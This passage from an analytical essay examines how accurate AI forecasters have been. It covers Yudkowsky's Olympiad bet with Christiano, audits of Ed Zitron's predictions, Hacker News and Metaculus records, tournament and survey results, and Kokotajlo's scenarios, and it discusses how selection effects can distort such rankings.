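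Garfinkel's distinction seems right, and it applies to Gwern too. An original argument is worth reading whatever its author's track record, because readers can judge the argument for themselves. They usually can't judge a probability given without an argument, so they need to know how accurate the author's earlier forecasts were.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky has one forecast with a stated probability, a deadline and an opponent. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, another leading researcher on AI risk, were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in jumps. They looked for a question on which they disagreed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky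 gave more than 16%. No money was at stake. Christiano wrote in February 2022 that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if he won.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the time limit, which was enough for gold and meant that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

Yudkowsky gave the event about twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result doubles the odds in his favour, which is one bit of evidence. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable on such questions should now put the probability that Yudkowsky is the better guide at about 67%. Taking their figures at face value, the Brier scores are 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Both are poor, though Yudkowsky's 16% was a minimum and he might have given a higher figure if pressed.

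Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and that didn't happen under his definition. The outcome depended on that definition, because in 2024 a DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, though it took far longer than they were allowed. Christiano's rule normally treated problem 6 as the hardest, but it switched to problem 3 when the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics. That was the case in 2024, and the system failed on problem 3.

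### Auditing a sceptic

Sceptics can also build a reputation on a selective record. Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and argues in his newsletter, which has more than 80,000 subscribers, that generative AI is a financial bubble with little practical use. Luu chose Zitron for *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across, which is a fair selection rule because it depends on fame rather than accuracy.

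In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 to $201 billion, and was up another 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company and Microsoft both grew by at least 15% in 2025. Luu also criticised Zitron's reasoning because it relied on an outside estimate of Facebook's traffic instead of the company's own accounts.

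*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more misses from the audit. Zitron expected Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, to sell at a fire-sale price, and thought even $10 billion implausible. It sold for $60 billion. Asked when the AI bubble would burst, he answered "No later than Q2 2026". In *AI Bubble 2027* (2025), he had defined bursting as a series of events in which big technology companies pull back, investment dries up, and AI companies wither because they can't raise money or go public. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in a record $81 billion offering.

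The documented misses in Ed Zitron's record run up to November 2025, according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026). Luu found that most of Zitron's predictions after that date either could not be proved wrong or had not yet come due. Whatever the reason for this change, his record will look better from now on without his forecasts having improved.

Zitron could still be right that investors are paying too much. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* compares the situation to the dot-com boom, in which Pets.com went bust even though the internet turned out even bigger than people had imagined. A crash in 2028 would support part of his case, but his 2026 deadline would still be wrong, just as Hinton's five-year deadline for radiologists would still be wrong if scan-reading software improved. Zitron's misses also don't count against other sceptics,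 some of whom Heer considers far more careful.

### A base rate from Hacker News

All these audits concern well-known people. A base rate also requires predictions by people nobody remembers, which HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) has collected from Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. Its archive covers 670 threads since 2008 and contains 14,035 measurable forecasts on many subjects, including AI. By late November 2026 it had graded 5,807 forecasts, and 41% of those "came true cleanly".

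According to the site's description of its method, it extracts the forecasts, groups similar ones and checks them against public sources once they fall due. Each gets a verdict of true, partially true, false or unresolvable. The description doesn't specify whether people or a language model did the grading. A model could do it with little effort. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, gave ChatGPT a thread from December 2015 and was delighted with its analysis. But a model that knows how things turned out may be as prone as a person to read forecasts generously, so anyone relying on the 41% should first check a sample of verdicts by hand.

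The yearly totals come to 2,325 true, 665 partially true, 2,679 false and 127 unresolvable. The 41% therefore leaves out the unresolvable cases and counts the partially true ones as wrong. Counting each partially true case as half correct would raise it to 47%.

Some of the predictions are also about years that haven't ended. Of 4,045 forecasts with a 2029 deadline, the site has marked 162 as true and only 7 as false. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can come true early but usually can't fail until the deadline passes, so the 96% hit rate among those marked so far is not a reliable estimate of the final rate. If we count only forecasts for years up to 2025, the hit rate falls to 39%.

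Asimov's accuracy of about 50% was slightly above the average forum user's, and Kurzweil's was far below it, but these scores don't show who was better at predicting, because the predictions differed in difficulty. Asimov was writing about a world decades away, while many of the forum's predictions were much easier. For example, HN Predictions highlights one user who said on 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month, which it did a week later.

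## What forecasts recorded in advance have shown

Recording forecasts in advance removes most of the discretion people have when they reconstruct a forecaster's record years later. Organisers publish the question, the deadline and the rule for deciding the outcome before anyone knows the answer. Forecasters enter their probabilities, and the organisers score every forecast, so misses count as much as hits.

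Doubters can also establish a record by registering their forecasts. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the blogger Taylor Lunt describes looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 over the failure of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Lunt then realised that "it doesn't count if I don't register my prediction publicly", and posted a set of rival predictions.

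### Metaculus and its early AI questions

Metaculus is a public forecasting website that also runs tournaments. A typical question in its *FutureEval Spring Results* asked whether March would be the warmest on record, the second or third warmest, the fourth to tenth, or outside the top ten. Entrants divided their probability among the four answers. March turned out to be the second or third warmest, and Metaculus then scored the forecasts by a fixed rule. It hid the professional forecasters' entries from the competing AI programs so that the programs couldn't copy them.

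Several papers have claimed that language models match superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. These papers tested the models on questions that had already resolved. *AI Forecasting in 2026* argues for using live tournaments rather than such tests, because information about the answers can leak into the tests.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Overall, the site's combined forecasts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about AI. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Someone who remembered only the benchmark questions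 would therefore wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too cautious overall.

The AI forecasts were only slightly better than chance. In the analysis, spreading probability evenly over all possible answers scores zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions across the site. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT or soon after it, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

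### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive argument. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the 38 concerned AI's results on well-known tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

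| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% receives a Brier penalty of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% receives 0.84. Christiano, who lost his bet with Yudkowsky, had given a probability of just under 8%, close to the experts' forecast and more than three times the superforecasters'.

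Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may simply be more hopeful about their own fields, but a reader who saw only the AI results might conclude that they understand technology better.

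Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

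These formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They are still a useful standard for judging anyone who correctly predicted AI progress, since that person may only have extended a trend.

The institute also tested whether accurate short-term forecasters held distinctive views about long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results don't support claims that the best forecasters are either relaxed or alarmed about AI, though 38 questions on mixed subjects may be too few to reveal a modest link. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters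 gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### The AI Digest survey

Most participants in the 2022 tournament were not following AI closely. The AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter, reached a very different group when it asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, 421 people answered. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

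| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
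| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents did well on most of the benchmarks, and their errors went in both directions. Their largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. So a group unusually excited about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it and expected more public concern than there was.

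Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The group with longer timelines was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark results may also be a poor test of whose timeline is right, because people expect a long wait for different reasons. Some think benchmarks will rise slowly, while others expect them to rise quickly but don't think high scores bring human-level machines much closer.

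Two well-known forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, came 3rd and 14th, which is weak evidence that a forecaster's reputation reflects accuracy. But Epoch AI doesn't say where other entrants with strong credentials finished, so these two may have been mentioned because they did well.

### Who came closest in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now tests forecasts about AI through monthly surveys, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The surveys cover superforecasters, the general public and the kind of experts policymakers would consult. In the panel's second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science, including how likely it was to help solve a Millennium Prize problem.

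AI has already exceeded some recorded forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey that asked about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The jump was real but less dramatic than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

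In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would take. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

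Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared a wider range of forecasts with events up to October 2026. He concluded that the leaders of AI companies had been the most accurate, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public the least accurate. The leaders were slightly too optimistic, and almost everyone else was too pessimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

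Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that events they expected in six months took six to 18 months. By the strict definition, many of those predictions were misses. They also came from speeches and interviews, whereas the panel's forecasts answered a fixed list of questions, so any comparison requires choosing which of the leaders' statements to include. The leaders' knowledge of unreleased models is a good reason to listen to them, but they are also raising money, which is a reason for caution. Progress was also unusually fast in this period, which favoured anyone who always expects AI to advance quickly.

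*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the public predictions it graded for 2025 were too optimistic about AI's capabilities, while many of the registered forecasts were too pessimistic. It suggests that one reason is that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect something impressive. Someone who judged opinion in 2025 only from quotable claims would have thought that people were overestimating AI, even though panels that also questioned less excitable people were underestimating it.

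Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored about 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest respondents had forecast, and 94% by September 2026. He blames his error on giving too much weight to the slower trend before 2024 and on not appreciating that, on a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, and his remaining questions on the panel will test that.

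### Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, earned much of his reputation with an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which he posted more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote a history of 2023 assuming the first had happened, and continued year by year. The scenario described growing hype about chatbots, American limits on chip exports to China, and a shift from making models bigger to making them run for longer before answering.

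Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summed up the result as "He got it all right", and then listed exceptions. The export limits came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected, and a predicted wave of AI propaganda didn't arrive. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write AI 2027, so he had an interest in recommending its lead author.

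Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario for an online workshop, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts after a trial day. According to the invitation, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), participants would write plausible histories of the future and criticise each other's, and they didn't need realistic views to take part.

It isn't clear how many comparable scenarios there were. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) mentions two small workshops and lists only some of the stories, without a total. In one story from that year, Katja (presumably Katja Grace) imagined a disk called Pepi that looked like a hockey puck, watched and listened to everything around its owner, and became a craze in 2025. No such device became a craze that year. But the story is not directly comparable to Kokotajlo's, because it mainly explores how AI systems might police one another, while he was trying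 to describe the most realistic future he could.

Judging by two small workshops, people probably wrote dozens of scenarios, not thousands. If 30 people had written one, and each scenario had a 1% chance of luckily matching events as well as Kokotajlo's did, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would. Luck could therefore explain his success, but it isn't the obvious explanation.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checked 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. The success rate fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024, as one would expect for a story in which each year builds on the last. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. One reader thought a prediction marked wrong, about hype fading in 2024, was correct.

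In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories and was probably wrong about propaganda. He attributed his successes to repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be, and said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

A commenter, Thane (2025), asked whether Kokotajlo had predicted unusually well or had just been paying attention when few others were. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the scenario "about right" at the time. He added that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention early and then extrapolate in fairly basic ways. That is a real skill, but colleagues who left no record apparently had it too, and it should give him less of an advantage now that so many people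 are watching AI.

AI 2027 was a new test of Kokotajlo's approach. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that by the end of 2025, progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. For instance, the scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

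The authors published their predictions in advance, but not a rule for combining them, so they had to choose one afterwards. The averages they display range from 58% to 66%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%, but they consider both methods worse. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace they meant to forecast, but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Vaguer claims were even more open to interpretation. In a comment at AI Futures Project, a reader objected that the authors had put the leading company's advantage at zero to two months without naming the company.

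Because events ran at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace, many of the dated predictions did not come true on time. Yet most other forecasters were further off, because they expected much less progress. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had studied the scenario and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The most dramatic part of AI 2027, in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within a year, is set at a date that has not yet arrived. Kokotajlo considers that part much harder to predict than anything in the 2021 scenario, so the accuracy of the predictions for 2025 is only limited evidence for it.

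### Selection within tournaments

Even when forecasts are recorded in advance, luck can put a forecaster at the top of a ranking. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench, which had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, most of them AI systems. On some questions, the forecasters could see the price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. After adjusting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten that price. Without the adjustment, a test that wrongly passes one forecaster in 20 would pass about 26 of the 527 on average, even if none were better than the market.

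Superforecasters are selected in a similar way. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that they are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers and that they earned the title through their results. The 2022 tournament tested them again on new questions, and they did much better than the public, which suggests that their earlier results were not just luck. But the experts, who hadn't been selected this way, did just as well.

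Forecasters also choose whether to take part. The AI Digest's respondents came mainly from its newsletter and its followers on X, so their accuracy doesn't show how well AI researchers in general would have done. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel reduces this problem by inviting particular kinds of experts and asking the public the same questions, but the people it invites can still decline.

Some forecasters also drop out of the panel. Its second survey had 335 experts and superforecasters, but only 264 completed both the first survey and the eighth, nine months later. If those who had done badly were more likely to leave, the panel would seem to improve even if nobody had learned anything. The institute partly addresses this by comparing the same people's answers in both surveys, but this can't show how those who left would have answered.

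The choice of questions is harder to fix. A question needs a clear answer by a known date, which favours benchmark scores over AI's wider effects. Even a carefully worded question can fail. The AI Digest had to void one about the persuasive abilities of OpenAI's models because the company dropped persuasion from its risk framework. For the largest questions, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that there are no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. They recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would at least show sooner whose forecasts are wrong.

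The superforecasters' poor results on AI suggest that skill in forecasting geopolitics doesn't fully carry over to AI. Assuming that little will change works well for many geopolitical questions, but it has led to poor forecasts about AI. But superforecasters can learn from their errors. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does.
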